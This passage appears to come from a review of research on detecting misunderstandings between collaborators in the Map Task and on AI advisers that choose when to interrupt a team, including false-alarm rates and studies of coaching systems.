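While all these observers infer beliefs from outside, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, asked people directly what they were thinking. They had 25 pairs do the Map Task by text chat, with one person guiding the other in drawing a route. The program stopped each pair when the drawing was a quarter, half and three quarters complete, and each person spent 10 to 20 seconds saying aloud what they were doing and what they thought their partner intended. Afterwards, participants went through their own actions one by one and labelled what they had been thinking, using screenshots and recordings of what they had said to help them remember. The resulting dataset contains 2,987 actions, each with the participant's own account of their thinking.

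In about half the sessions, the guide could watch the other person draw. In the sessions that the researchers set aside for training models, people judged that their partner had understood them and was aligned with them at an average of 66% of actions when the guide could see the drawing, compared with 49% when the guide could not. But the routes were no better: average accuracy was 0.65 with the view and 0.67 without it. Twenty-five pairs are too few to rule out a small difference.

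The researchers then asked language models to predict the label a person would give to the next action. The models were least accurate at predicting people's own reasoning. GPT-5.5 predicted it correctly about 30% of the time for guides and 60% for followers. For followers, it was more accurate on the team's goal (about 70%) and on what the person thought the partner intended (about 73%).

Chen and colleagues take this to mean that models handle what is public in a conversation better than what is private. That makes sense, but the questions were not equally difficult. The question about one's own reasoning had six possible answers, the one about the partner had five and the one about the goal had four, and some answers were far more common than others. In the test sessions, "understood and aligned" was the right answer about the partner roughly 65% of the time. GPT-5.5 answered that question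 correctly about 55% of the time, averaged over guides and followers, so a program that always gave the most common answer would probably have beaten it. A small Qwen model trained on the dataset did much better with followers, at 84%, but not with guides.

Knowing what a person was thinking also helped little. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the person's own labels, its accuracy at predicting the type of a follower's next action rose by about two percentage points, from 56% to 58% in sessions with the view and from 59% to 61% in those without.

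The dataset records whether people felt aligned, but not what each person believed, such as which landmark they had in mind, so it cannot show when two people felt aligned but were wrong. The search transcripts could fill this gap. The search traces record beliefs about particular rooms and boxes, but the people who held those beliefs never confirmed them. People's accounts of their own thinking can also be inaccurate, since someone who has finished a task may describe their thinking as neater than it was.

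### When to interrupt

Suppose the software calculates that two people probably mean different meadows. If it has enough information, it could tell them which meadow is right. Otherwise, it can tell them that they seem to have different places in mind and let them sort it out. The second message requires much less information, and it avoids the risk in the art-theft puzzle of spreading one person's mistake to everyone.

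A pause takes time, though, and false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Li, Gatt and Poesio found a misunderstanding in 1.8% of references in the original Map Task conversations. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of misunderstandings and raise a false alarm on 5% of the other references. Out of 1,000 references, it would catch 16 of the 18 misunderstandings and stop the pair another 49 times unnecessarily. About three in four alarms would be false, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

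The same detector would be much more useful where misunderstandings are common. Landmarks that appeared twice on one map were misunderstood in 12% of references. In 1,000 such references, the detector would catch 108 misunderstandings and raise 44 false alarms, so about seven in ten alarms would be right. An adviser could therefore stay quiet most of the time and check understanding only when a name is ambiguous, or at what Lindley and colleagues call "consequential moments", when a mistake would be hard to undo.

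*Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach that builds in this restraint. It learns from recorded games what teams intend to do, such as rescuing the victims at City Hall, and steps in during the task. Its evaluation subtracts the time people spend on each interruption from the team's score. The coach interrupted an average of 3.9 times in one task and 2.3 times in the other, and the researchers report that coached teams still scored higher. This is better evidence than a simulation because real people received the advice. But the coach addressed intentions, so the result does not show that correcting factual beliefs would help as much.

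Another group at MIT has built a coordinator that infers each teammate's plan and what teammates understand of one another's plans. According to MIT AeroAstro, it intervenes when the plans are incompatible by correcting people's beliefs about each other, telling them what to do, or asking a question. This avoids many useless interruptions, because two people can hold different beliefs and still have compatible plans.

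A team that cannot stop during a mission can compare accounts afterwards. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people who have just played Minecraft with an AI partner. They can replay the mission from either player's point of view and ask GPT-4 about the AI's experience. The review cannot help the victims in that mission, but a false alarm at that stage does little harm.

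The mission with the swapped legends would be a good place to test whether pausing helps. One group of teams could play without an adviser, a second with an adviser that stops them at random moments to compare what the markers mean, and a third with one that stops them only when ToMCAT detects a difference. The second group is essential because any pause to compare legends would expose the swap. Comparing the second and third groups would test whether ToMCAT finds better moments to pause than chance does.
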